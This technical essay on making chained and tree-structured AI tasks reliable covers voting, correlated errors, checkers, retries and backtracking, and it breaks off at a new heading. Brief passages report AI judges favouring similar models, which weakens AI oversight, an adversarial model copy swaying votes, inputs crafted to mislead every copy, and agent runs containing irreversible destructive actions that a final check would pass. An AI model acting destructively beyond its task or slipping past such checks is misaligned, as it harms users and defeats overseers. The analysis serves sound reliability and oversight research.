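Only the last row shows the full benefit of a majority vote. In the other rows, the error is proportional to *ε* instead of *ε*², which may not be enough to keep it from growing over repeated rounds. Suppose each round of iterated amplification combines ten answers and so multiplies the error by ten. If the good copies always agree, voting on each answer first leaves an error of about 30*ε*², which is less than *ε* whenever *ε* is below 3.3%. If the good copies sometimes lose to a bad proposal, they must lose less than about once in 30 times to keep the error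 from growing each round, however small *ε* was at the start.

Christiano gives several reasons why agreement is hard to reach. The most basic is that a question may have many right answers. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and a copy picks among them at random. If the copies with good answers can't agree on one, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the others, and the error rate can't fall below 1%. A vote on exact matches can even raise the error rate. If 98% of replies are spread evenly over 200 good answers and 2% go to a single bad one, the bad answer is the most common, and more votes make it more likely to win.

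Voting on a series of decisions adds another difficulty, because three copies may each propose a sensible first action from a different plan. Choosing one commits the group to a plan that only one copy fully understands, and if that copy fails later, the other two can't carry on. Christiano answers that the copies would have to agree on a shared record of the plan as well as on the action. In MAKER, the position of the disks and the previous move already make up the whole record. In a decomposition tree, each split would need a note on how to combine the subanswers, so that any copy could combine them.

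The copies must also be roughly equal in ability. An adversarial copy that is much more capable than the others could sway the choice between two good-looking proposals toward one with a flaw the others can't see. This matters little if all the votes come from the same model, but it could be a problem in a tree that mixes strong and weak models.

Discussion and voting also leave each copy less time for the question itself. On a fixed budget, each of three voters gets about a third of the time. Their majority vote, counted without error, is still more accurate than one answer with a 1% error rate as long as each hurried answer is wrong less than 5.9% of the time. A third of the time may well be enough for a leaf that takes a minute to read, but it may not be for one that depends on a long chain of reasoning.

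Christiano's model also assumes that failure depends on the copy and not on the question. If nearly every copy makes the same mistake on a question, the vote will give the wrong answer too.

A preliminary experiment with a more general version of MAKER uses a similar form of voting on an actual tree. Some model calls propose ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems and combine the answers, and other calls vote for one of the proposals. The system repeats this on each part, up to a fixed depth, then proposes several combined answers at each merge and votes on those too. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reports that requiring more votes raised accuracy to 100% on products of two five-digit numbers and to 95% on products of two six-digit numbers. The proposed splits can differ because the voting calls only have to recognize a good one, and in multiplication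 it is fairly easy to see whether a split is sound.

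## When repeated answers share the same mistake

If the sentence in report 14 about someone else's earlier trial is unclear enough, three readers may all misread it the same way and vote unanimously for the wrong answer.

Drawing each answer from a model with a new random seed doesn't prevent repeated answers from sharing a mistake. The draws are independent for any one question, but some questions are more misleading than others. If one answer is wrong, the question is more likely to be a misleading one, so the next answer is more likely to be wrong too. Errors in repeated answers are therefore correlated across a set of questions.

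### A floor that more votes cannot lower

Suppose a share *q* of reports misleads every reader, and readers err independently with probability *p* on the rest. A vote among readers is always wrong on the misleading reports, so its overall error rate is *q* plus (1 − *q*) times its error rate on the other reports. Adding readers reduces only the second term.

In every row of the table, a single reading is wrong 1% of the time. The rows differ in how much of that 1% comes from reports that mislead everyone. Software does the splits and merges of the counting tree, so only the 27 readings can fail.

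| Reports that mislead every reader | Error of a majority of three | Total right, three votes | Total right, unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 97% | 97% |
| 0.5% | 0.51% | 87% | 87% |
| 1% | 1% | 76% | 76% |

If one mistake in ten comes from misleading reports, the vote's error is four times what it would be if the readers' mistakes were independent. Adding a fourth or fifth reader would barely reduce the error in any of the last three rows.

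Majority voting can raise the error rate even when no question misleads every reader. Suppose readers are wrong 70% of the time on a tenth of the questions and 2% of the time on the others. A single answer is wrong 8.8% of the time on average. Three votes lower this to 7.9%, but nine votes raise it to 9.0%, and the rate approaches 10% as more votes are added. The first few votes remove most of the errors on the easy questions, and after that extra votes mainly make the wrong answer more likely to win on the hard ones.

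The 50% error rate at which more votes stop helping applies only to yes-or-no questions, where all wrong answers agree. McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987), in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, studied votes won by the most common answer. If errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong answers, more votes help as long as each voter does better than random guessing. With four possible answers, such as a count from zero to three reports, each voter must be right more than 25% of the time. McAllister, Sun and Vouk add that one especially tempting wrong answer can make a large set of possible answers behave like a small one.

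### How many independent votes the copies are worth

A common way to summarize correlation is the effective number of votes. Suppose *n* votes have the same error rate *e*, and the errors of every pair have correlation *r*. The share of wrong votes then has a variance of *e*(1 − *e*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. With *m* independent votes it would be *e*(1 − *e*)/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

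*m* stays below 1/*r* however large *n* gets. In the second row of the table, *r* is about 0.1, so three votes are worth 2.5 independent ones, and no number of votes is worth more than ten independent ones.

The formula describes how much the share of wrong votes varies, which can differ greatly from how often the majority is wrong. With nine independent votes, each with a 1% error rate, the majority would be wrong on about one question in 80 million. In the second row, it is wrong on one question in a thousand even with unlimited votes.

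The correlation between workers' errors gives a better estimate of how many independent votes their answers are worth when errors are common. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) calculates the results of nine simulated yes-or-no votes. Each worker normally errs 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases a shared problem, such as a bad search result, raises this to 80%. Apart from that shared problem, the workers err independently. A single worker is then wrong 26% of the time and the majority of nine 11.57% of the time, compared with 1.96% for the majority if shared failures never happened. The errors have a correlation of 0.17, which gives an estimate of 3.8 independent votes. The majority is actually about as accurate as a majority of five independent votes with the same 26% error rate.

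A tree can add a smaller loss when its branches pass up only their majority verdicts. With three branches of three workers, this raises the error from 11.57% to 12.42%. If each branch passes up its vote count instead, the error stays at 11.57%.

Agreement is also a poor sign of correctness in this model. If workers err 90% of the time during a shared failure, 24% of unanimous verdicts are wrong. A builder who reviews only close votes would miss all of these errors.

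### Why correlation hurts a vote but helps a chain

Correlation has the opposite effect on a chain in which every step must be right. A chain of ten steps, each with a 5% error rate, succeeds 60% of the time if the errors are independent. If the errors always coincide, so that each run is either all right or all wrong, the chain succeeds 95% of the time. Both cases produce about 50 mistakes in 100 runs, but independent mistakes affect about 40 runs, while coinciding ones affect only five.

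The two effects are compatible because they concern different pairs of answers. The reviewer wants the three readings of report 14 to fail independently when she takes a vote. When she computes the total, she would rather have the errors on reports 14 and 22 fall in the same tree than in two separate trees, where they would spoil both. This assumes that the error rates stay fixed. Clustering doesn't make any single reading more accurate, and it can leave the tree almost useless on the questions where the errors cluster.

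Khanal and colleagues claim that positive correlation between steps makes long tasks fail exponentially more often. They correctly show that it increases the variance of the number of failed steps, but then conclude that fewer runs can be free of failures. The chance that two steps with error rate *ε* are both right is (1 − *ε*)² plus the covariance of their errors, so positive correlation raises it. At a 5% error rate, both steps succeed 90.25% of the time if their errors are independent and 95% of the time if their errors coincide, but the bound in the paper's appendix puts the second figure at 86% or less. The paper's lower limit on task failure also grows exponentially with the number of steps, so it would eventually exceed 100%.

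Their data don't isolate correlation either. They predicted each model's success rate on long tasks by raising its success rate on short ones to the fourth power. For Qwen3 30B, this predicts 33%, but the model achieved 22%. However, the long tasks take people at least six times as long as the short ones, and the sixth power predicts 19%. Even the fourth power predicts an average of only 46% on long tasks across all ten models, which achieved 50.5%.

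An error rate that rises during a run makes long tasks fail more often than you would predict from the early steps. If the first five steps have a 5% error rate and the last five have 10%, all ten succeed 46% of the time, compared with 60% if the rate stayed at 5%. Self-conditioning doesn't have this effect when every step must be right, because it raises the error rate only after a mistake, and by then the run has already failed.

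A builder can see which effect dominates by measuring the error rate at each step among runs that are still correct. If the rate rises, later steps are harder or the model is getting worse, and if it falls, mistakes are probably concentrated in a minority of runs.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers faced the problem of shared mistakes long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested in 1984 whether such programs fail independently.

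Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

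Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Programs written at different universities still failed on the same cases. One program from Virginia failed on 71 cases, and two programs from California also failed on all 71.

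Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them, but it has to allow for both 0 and 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot about 180. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not with the programs' limited precision. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge, not to the specification.

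In their counts, the average program failed on about 700 cases in a million. For an average group of three, two or more programs failed on about 37 in a million, compared with about 1 if failures were independent. If two failing programs always outvote the third, a vote would have cut failures about 19-fold, a large gain but far less than the 640-fold reduction expected under independence. Knight and Leveson likewise conclude that the method may still work, but that calculations assuming independence overstate its reliability. They caution that their result comes from one application.

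### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Writing many versions of a program used to be too expensive for most purposes. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made it cheap and that people have started trying it again. It therefore matters whether the models make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On a public leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

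Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by 2 points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second after adjusting for other characteristics. A shared architecture added 8 points on the second leaderboard. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

Mistakes in the answer keys may explain part of this last pattern. If a key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the true answer and appear to share an error. The measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question, which matters just as much to a vote.

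*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that combines the two. It takes the observed agreement between two models, subtracts the agreement expected by chance given their accuracies, and divides by the largest possible excess over chance. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to each option, but the measure also works with single answers.

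Suppose two models are each right on 90% of four-option questions. By chance they would agree 81.3% of the time, 81% on right answers and 0.3% on wrong ones. If they are both wrong on 5% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 3%, they agree 88% of the time, 85% on right answers and 3% on wrong ones. The measure is then (0.88 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.36.

Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. When they had nine models judge other models' written answers, the judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. A weaker link remained after adjusting for the judged models' accuracy. Using a different model as a judge therefore doesn't guarantee an independent opinion.

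*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 difficult questions and found 160 that all of them got wrong. A vote among those models would also have gotten these questions wrong, so its error rate would have been at least about 1.3%. These were older models, and a current set would presumably miss fewer.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The paper attributes this shortfall to correlated errors. Giving weak models the same vote as strong ones may also have contributed. McAllister and colleagues show that a majority can do worse than its best member even when errors are independent.

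At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weak evidence for the paper's inference that the group "knows" the answer. If each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

### A claim of 3.4 errors per million

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that relies on models making errors independently. It divides a task into small actions, sends each action to several models and takes the most common answer. If each model has a 5% error rate and the errors are independent, a vote among five models would be wrong 0.12% of the time, and a vote among 13 about once in a million. The paper reports an error rate of 3.4 per million actions, the target of the Six Sigma quality standard in manufacturing.

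The paper treats repeated answers as independent because they are sampled with different random seeds and some randomness in word choice, and it cites earlier work on sampling several lines of reasoning. This makes the answers independent for a given action, but it can't help with actions that mislead every model. The paper also reports correlations of 0.42 for repeated answers from one model, 0.18 with more randomness, and 0.08 across model families.

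Even the lowest of these correlations is far too high for the claimed result under the paper's own model, where the answers are all right or all wrong together with probability *r* and independent otherwise. At a correlation of 0.08 and an error rate of 5%, shared errors alone cause failures in 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.4% of actions, or 4,000 per million. Other patterns of error with the same correlation could cause fewer failures, but the proof doesn't show that the errors follow such a pattern.

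With 13 votes, the system can keep to 3.4 errors per million only if the correlation between errors is at most about 0.00005. Patel and colleagues conclude that it tolerates a correlation of about 0.99, but their formula gives the smallest share of cases in which errors must be independent, not the largest correlation the system can tolerate.

The experiments don't settle the matter. The main results table lists error rates without the number of actions they are based on. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 3.4 per million would take about 880,000 actions without a mistake. The paper also reports that voting failed on ambiguous tasks and on tasks that needed knowledge none of the models had. Errors aren't diverse in these cases, but the paper presents the failures as confirming its assumption that they are.

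### Making the same mistake less likely

Mixing models is the easiest remedy, but the leaderboard results suggest that changing company or architecture alone helps by only a few points. Choosing models whose errors differ on the builder's own questions should work better than choosing by brand. Adding weaker models can also make the result worse, as the vote on Colombian law shows.

A less expensive way to vary the answers is to give one model different instructions. In *DIANOIA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), one model proposes solutions in three roles. The first looks for the fewest steps, the second verifies each step and the third tries unconventional methods. Other calls then review the proposals. On a set of short programming problems, going from one reviewer to three raised accuracy from 84.6% to 85.8% and used 2.6 times as many tokens. The paper's theory predicts a much larger gain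 for independent reviewers, and *DIANOIA* notes that correlation between reviewers would limit how far the error can fall. This comparison changes the number of reviewers, so it doesn't measure how much the roles reduce correlation.

Changing the evidence or the split addresses the cause more directly. If three readers all get the same misleading paragraph of report 14, they face the same ambiguity whatever their instructions. The reviewer could instead give one of them the trial's registration record, or ask one what each group of patients received rather than whether there was a placebo group. Regrouping the 27 reports would not help, because every reader would still answer the same question from the same sentence.

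Knight and Leveson make a similar recommendation, based on hardware design. Hardware designers work out how several parts could fail from one cause, then change the design to remove that cause, rather than trusting separate teams to produce different designs by chance.

### Counting coincidences on 900 reports

A builder can test for shared mistakes as Knight and Leveson did. She runs several readers on questions with known answers, uses their separate error rates to calculate how many questions more than one reader would get wrong if their errors were independent, and compares that with the actual number. Without known answers, she could not detect mistakes that all the readers shared. Some earlier experiments on N-version programming had this problem because they counted an output as correct whenever the versions agreed.

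Suppose the reviewer has three readers go through her 900 reports with known answers, and each makes nine mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, she should expect two or more readers to be wrong on about 0.27 reports. Suppose she finds three reports on which all three are wrong. The chance of at least three coincidences under independence is about 0.3%, so the readers almost certainly share mistakes. (Knight and Leveson used a normal approximation, which is unsuitable for counts this small.)

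In the sample, the majority is wrong on 3 of 900 reports, or 0.33%. This is about a third of a single reader's error rate, but eleven times the rate expected if errors were independent. With software doing the splits and merges, the counting tree would be right about 91% of the time, compared with 76% without voting and 99% if errors were independent. The correlation between errors is about 0.33, which makes the three votes equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. Because the sample contains only three majority errors, the true error rate of the vote could be anywhere from 0.07% to 1.0%.

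Finding no coincidences would show only, with 95% confidence, that the vote fails on at most about 0.33% of reports, which would not prove independence. To confirm the 0.03% that independence predicts, she would need about 10,000 known answers with no failed votes. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no feasible experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical software.

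### Inputs on which every copy fails

Paul Christiano separates the problem of such inputs, which he calls security amplification, from the random failures that reliability amplification addresses. The aim is to turn a system that fails on some inputs into one for which bad inputs are much harder to find. He focuses on how hard they are to find rather than how often they occur on average, because an opponent may search for them deliberately. Even if a misleading report turns up by chance only once in a million times, that rarity offers little protection when someone can write one on purpose.

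Christiano proposes breaking the task up so that each copy handles only a small, simple piece of the input. For report 14, one reader could list the trials the report mentions, another could say which trial a given sentence describes, and a third could say what the patients in that trial received. A sentence that misleads a reader doing all three tasks at once may not mislead a reader doing only one of them.

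This approach works only if the pieces are less likely to mislead readers than the whole. If every reader still gets "which trial does this sentence describe?" wrong, the split has only moved the failure to a smaller question. And if the step that merges the answers has to reread the whole report, it receives the same bad input that the split was meant to break up.

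## Checking answers and going back to repair them

A vote can only choose among the answers it receives, so it fails when most readers make the same mistake. A checker can instead reject them all. In the counting tree, the checker might be a second reader who sees the answer for report 14 and the sentence it is based on, then either accepts the answer or sends the report back for another reading.

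### What a checker adds

Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right, *f* the chance that the checker rejects a right answer (false rejection), and *m* the chance that it accepts a wrong one (false acceptance). A share *p*(1 − *f*) of all answers is right and passes, and a share (1 − *p*)*m* is wrong and passes. Accepted answers are therefore right with probability

*p*(1 − *f*)/(*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*m*).

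Suppose readers are right 90% of the time, and the checker rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. Then 81% of answers are right and pass, and 3% are wrong and pass, so 0.81/0.84, or 96.4%, of accepted answers are right. Because 84% of answers pass, a node takes about 1.2 attempts and 1.2 checks on average. A majority of three readers would do slightly better, at 97.2%, but only if the readers' errors were independent.

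The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Checking multiplies the odds that an answer is right by (1 − *f*)/*m*, which is 3 here, so odds of 9 to 1 become 27 to 1. Halving the false acceptance rate *m* doubles the resulting odds. A false rejection mostly leads to another attempt, so a strict checker can still be worth using.

| Checker | False rejection | False acceptance | Accepted answers right | Attempts per node | All 27 leaves right |
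|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90% | 1 | 6% |
| Lenient | 2% | 60% | 93.6% | 1.1 | 17% |
| As above | 10% | 30% | 96.4% | 1.2 | 37% |
| Strict | 50% | 5% | 98.9% | 2.2 | 74% |

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that the formula gives an upper limit on the chance of ending up with a right answer. With a limited number of attempts, that chance is the formula's value times the chance that at least one attempt passes. With the checker from the example, this comes to 81% for one attempt, 94% for two and 96% for three, and further attempts can't raise it above 96.4%.

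### Retrying a hard node until something passes

That calculation gives every node the same *p*. Suppose instead that nine nodes in ten are easy, and their answers are right 99% of the time, while one in ten is hard, and its answers are right 9% of the time. The average is still 90%, and the checker is unchanged.

| Attempts allowed | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
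| 1 | 81.0% | 3.0% | 16.0% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 4.8% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 91.3% | 5.9% | 2.8% |
| Unlimited | 92.0% | 8.0% | 0% |

The second attempt adds nine points of right answers and less than two of wrong ones. The third adds about as many wrong answers as right ones, and later attempts add more wrong answers than right ones. By then nearly all the retries are on hard nodes, where about three out of four accepted answers are wrong. If readers never get a node right, this checker will accept a wrong answer within ten attempts 97% of the time.

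This helps explain why *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that when accepting a wrong answer is penalized, the best number of attempts is often below ten, however much computing power is available. Problems also vary a lot in difficulty in practice. The small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves competition problems 27% of the time on average, according to Iyengar. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. The measured success rates imply 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

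A tree therefore needs a limit on retries and a way to report "no answer" to the level above. *VReAct* (2026) describes a design for AI agents in which each level of checking can reject an answer only a fixed number of times. An agent that reaches this limit abstains and names the level that failed, instead of returning a worse answer. In the counting tree, a reviewer who saw an abstention on report 14 would know to split that question further or look up the trial's registration record.

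### Checkers that share the reader's blind spots

An unclear sentence that misleads the first reader may well mislead a checker who reads it too. If every wrong answer came from sentences that misled both, the checker would accept all the wrong answers. It would still reject 10% of right answers, so accepted answers would be right 89% of the time, slightly less often than with no checker. Checking helps only if the checker accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones.

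Adding more checkers doesn't solve this. Suppose a third of wrong answers look right to every checker, so each checker accepts them 90% of the time, as it does right answers, and always rejects the other wrong answers. One checker then still accepts 30% of wrong answers. A majority vote of three accepts 97.2% of both the right answers and the deceptive wrong ones, so accepted answers are still right 96.4% of the time, and no number of such checkers can raise that rate.

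A third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, were judged correct by at least six of the eight language models that Iyengar considered as judges. Iyengar also proves that a majority vote among checks lowers the ceiling on accuracy when it raises false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances. The judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

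False acceptance also depends on who gives the answers. On three sets of programming tasks, Iyengar found that tests passed a larger share of wrong programs when a stronger model had written the programs. A builder should therefore measure false acceptance on mistakes her current readers make. If mistakes are rare, this requires many reports whose correct answers are known. At a 1% error rate, 900 such reports yield about nine wrong answers, and if a checker accepts three of them, its actual false acceptance rate could be anywhere from 7% to 70%.

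### Checking every node, every merge or only the root

Checking later takes fewer checks, but each rejection throws away more work. The table shows the expected amount of work for the counting tree when software does the splits and merges. It assumes a perfect checker that can't identify which reading was wrong, so a rejection means repeating every reading below the rejected answer.

| Check after | Readings at 1% error | Checks | Readings at 10% error | Checks |
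|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each reading | 27.3 | 27.3 | 30 | 30 |
| Each count of three reports | 27.8 | 9.3 | 37 | 12 |
| Each count of nine reports | 29.6 | 3.3 | 70 | 8 |
| The total | 35.4 | 1.3 | 464 | 17 |

If a check takes as much work as a reading, checking after each count of nine takes the least work overall when readers err 1% of the time, and checking after each count of three takes the least when they err 10% of the time. But that assumption is realistic only where a large result is easy to check, as a computer program is when good tests exist. Checking a count of 5 out of nine requires going back to the nine reports, so early checks are also the easiest in a tree like this one.

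Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, compared early and late checks in a chain of four models. The first extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote a report and the fourth reviewed it. They planted 346 wrong figures after the first stage. Without checks, 60.7% of these survived to the final report, compared with 58.4% with a check at the end and 16.2% with the same check after every handoff.

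They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether a system checks at all. The comparison can't show this, because the check at the end could only report errors, and no later step could correct them. A late check that sent the work back for repair might have done much better.

Their measurements of detection are more informative. GPT-4o, judging without the filings, flagged 72.0% of the planted errors after the first stage and 50.9% after the last. A program that compared numbers with reference values found 91.9% and 67.1%. Checking after the last stage therefore missed more errors, but still caught over half. A wrong cost figure is easier to recognize as a number in a list than after someone has turned it into a percentage and then a sentence about "cost headwinds."

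This contradicts the paper's claim that nearly 90% of errors are beyond recovery by the last handoff. The paper bases that claim on the third check, which flagged 10.7% of the errors. That appears to be a percentage of all 346 errors, though only about a quarter of them were still in the text by then. The third check would then have flagged roughly four in ten of the errors that remained.

Catching an error also didn't guarantee a repair. In 87 of 266 interventions, the check removed a wrong figure but the next model failed to use the correction, which left a gap in the report. The check wrongly rejected only one correct value, but it had reference values to compare with, which most trees don't have.

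Early checks don't have to slow a tree down. *interwhen* (2026) runs its checks alongside the main model and interrupts it only when a check fails, so a run without violations takes no longer than it would without checks. The checks still use computing power, and any work built on an answer before its check fails is wasted. If an action would change something outside the model, the system can instead hold it back until the check is complete.

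### Going back to the first wrong node

Backtracking means finding the earliest wrong node, discarding everything that depends on it and redoing only that part. To correct the false yes on report 14, the reviewer rereads the report and repeats the three merges above it. The table shows how much work this takes if she discovers the error only after the tree is complete.

| First wrong operation | What she has to redo | Operations |
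|---|---|---|
| Root merge | The root merge | 1 |
| Merge of three reports | That merge and two above it | 3 |
| Reading of one report | The reading and three merges | 4 |
| Split of three reports | Everything below it and three merges | 7 |
| Split of nine reports | Everything below it and the merges above | 18 |
| Root split | The whole tree | 53 |

If every operation is equally likely to be the faulty one, she redoes about six on average when she can locate the fault, compared with all 53 when she can't. The root split is worth checking before anyone reads a report, because repairing a fault there takes one operation if she finds it immediately and 53 if she finds it at the end. She can also stop early if correcting a leaf doesn't change the result of the merge above it, as often happens in the "any?" tree, since nothing higher up then needs redoing.

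Backtracking can also make up for some of a checker's errors. When a system builds an answer step by step and uses a trained model to score the partial answers, small mistakes in the scores can add up over many steps. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) finds that a sampling method with backtracking reduces this buildup and can be exponentially faster than simple sampling, though the computation it needs still grows with the square of the number of steps.

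Some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can't be undone by going back, so they need a check before the action. Backtracking also fails if the system discards the later work but keeps the false belief it was based on. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that some agents did this when they made new plans.

### First mistakes in 2,518 agent runs

The largest study of what happens after a first mistake is *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, by Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026). They collected 2,518 runs by AI agents: 1,851 tasks in a computer terminal, 565 software repairs and 102 analyses of biological data. The agents ran on models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in each run, counting a step as wrong only if it was a bad decision on the evidence available at the time and led away from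 a solution. The researchers published 1,423 of the runs as a benchmark called TRAVERSE.

After a first mistake, agents recovered, meaning they still solved the task, in 30.5% of runs. In 38.5% they never showed signs of noticing the mistake, and in 72.6% they kept going without correcting it. In 13.7% they showed no sign of noticing the mistake, did not correct it and did not solve the task. The study used language models to judge whether agents had noticed.

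This measure of recovery doesn't distinguish a repaired mistake from one that turned out not to matter. Agents solved the task after a mistake in about three quarters of the software repairs but fewer than one in five terminal tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because a failing test can reveal a mistake the agent missed in its own reasoning. The overall rate of 30.5% therefore depends on the mix of tasks, and they call their findings on recovering from and noticing mistakes directional.

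Noticing a mistake barely changed the chance of solving the task. In software repair, agents recovered 76% of the time whether or not they noticed. In terminal tasks, they recovered 18% of the time if they noticed and 16% if they didn't. Noticing may still help, because serious mistakes are more likely to trigger an error message, so agents may mostly have noticed the ones that were hardest to repair.

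The annotators found no single first mistake in 588 failed runs, 43% of all failures, so there was no particular step to go back to. This also affects the finding that about 84% of failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct, because a run with no step marked wrong automatically counts as ending that way.

Between 3 and 14 of the runs counted as solved also included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which model judged them. A check on the root answer alone would have passed these runs.

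### Why a wrong step often follows another

In software repair, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one, or 13.7 times as often. In terminal tasks, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%, a 10.9-fold difference. Rahman and colleagues take this as evidence that errors spread from step to step.

Some mistakes surely do cause others, but differences in difficulty could produce ratios this large even if none did. Suppose one run in ten is so hard that 45% of its steps are wrong, the other runs have 1% wrong steps, and errors within each run are independent. A step would then be wrong 38% of the time after a wrong step and 3.6% of the time after a correct one, a ratio of almost 11, because most wrong steps occur in the hard runs.

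The ratio also combines propagated errors with self-conditioning. A language model classified 58% of the mistakes in the first third of a run as fresh errors, but only 39% in the last third. This is consistent with propagation, although a second model often classified individual mistakes differently.

The running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues was a better test of causation because they planted the errors themselves. A similar test for agents would insert a wrong step into runs that were going well and compare the results with unaltered copies of the same runs.

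The figures also imply that runs of wrong steps were short, at about 1.7 steps in software repair and 2.4 in terminal tasks. Agents usually went back to making locally correct decisions, often without fixing the damage, so the latest step is a poor place for a checker to look for the fault.

### Judges that can't find the first mistake

Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to read each TRAVERSE run and name the first wrong step. The table shows the models' results on software repair. The last two columns, calculated from the precision and recall in the paper, cover the simpler task of telling failed runs from correct ones.

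| Judge | Exact step found | Within three steps | Failed runs accepted | Correct runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27% | 46% | 29% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 49% | 18% | 55% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19% | 32% | 26% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 31% | 34% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12% | 31% | 38% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 17% | 68% | 17% |

No judge found the exact step in more than a third of the terminal runs either. GPT-5.5 did best there, with 32%. It found the exact step in 63% of the much shorter biology runs.

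The last two columns, false acceptance and false rejection, can be put directly into the checker formula. Acceptance by GPT-5.5 multiplies the odds that a run is right by 2.5, and acceptance by Claude Opus 4.6 multiplies them by 1.2. If 90% of runs were right before checking, about 96% of the runs GPT-5.5 accepted would be right, at 2.4 attempts per run, compared with about 92% for Claude Opus 4.6. However, these judges assessed runs of around 30 steps. Checking one reading against one sentence is far easier, which is another reason to check small nodes.

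Backtracking can work even when the estimated location of the first mistake is slightly off. A system that goes back three steps further than the step GPT-5.5 identifies would reach the first mistake in about half of the software runs, though it would have to redo a few good steps.

The researchers then trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 annotated runs. Most steps are correct, and a model that calls every step correct would score 50% if its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect steps were averaged. The researchers multiplied the two instead, so such a model scores zero. They report that Scout located first mistakes better than the leading models did, including in biology runs, which were not in its training data.

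They also used Scout to choose among several complete runs of the same task.

| Test | One run | Chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chosen by Gemini 3 Flash | Chosen by Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) | 81.8% | 84.3% | 80.9% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | 75.6% | 75.8% | 77.4% | 78.0% |

On the biology tasks, success rose from 50.1% to 53.2%. The fairest comparison is between the three judges, because they chose from the same runs, while the first column shows the result of a single attempt. Scout's lead over the better Gemini model is about five tasks on Terminal-Bench and three on SWE-bench, so only the first looks substantial. Most of Scout's training runs came from terminal tasks, which may explain the difference. The judges chose among finished runs, which isn't backtracking, so these results don't test Rahman and colleagues' suggestion of using a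 checker to stop a run as soon as it goes wrong.

### Self-correction before and after reasoning models

Shared blind spots are most extreme when a model checks its own answer. *VReAct* summarizes findings from 2023 and 2024 as showing that self-checking without outside feedback lowers accuracy. The checker formula shows how this can happen. If a model is right 90% of the time, and checking changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones and repairs 30% of its wrong answers, its accuracy falls to 88.5%.

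This result holds less well for models that reason at length, which often catch their own mistakes as they work. The wrong drafts that Cheng and colleagues planted barely affected the strongest of these models, but did mislead weaker ones.

TRAVERSE suggests that outside feedback still matters for agents. The agents acknowledged their first mistake in most runs, but usually after an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught it in only about one run in seven. A wrong count in a decomposition tree produces no error message, so a builder shouldn't rely on the model that made the mistake to find it.

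### Checking only where answers disagree

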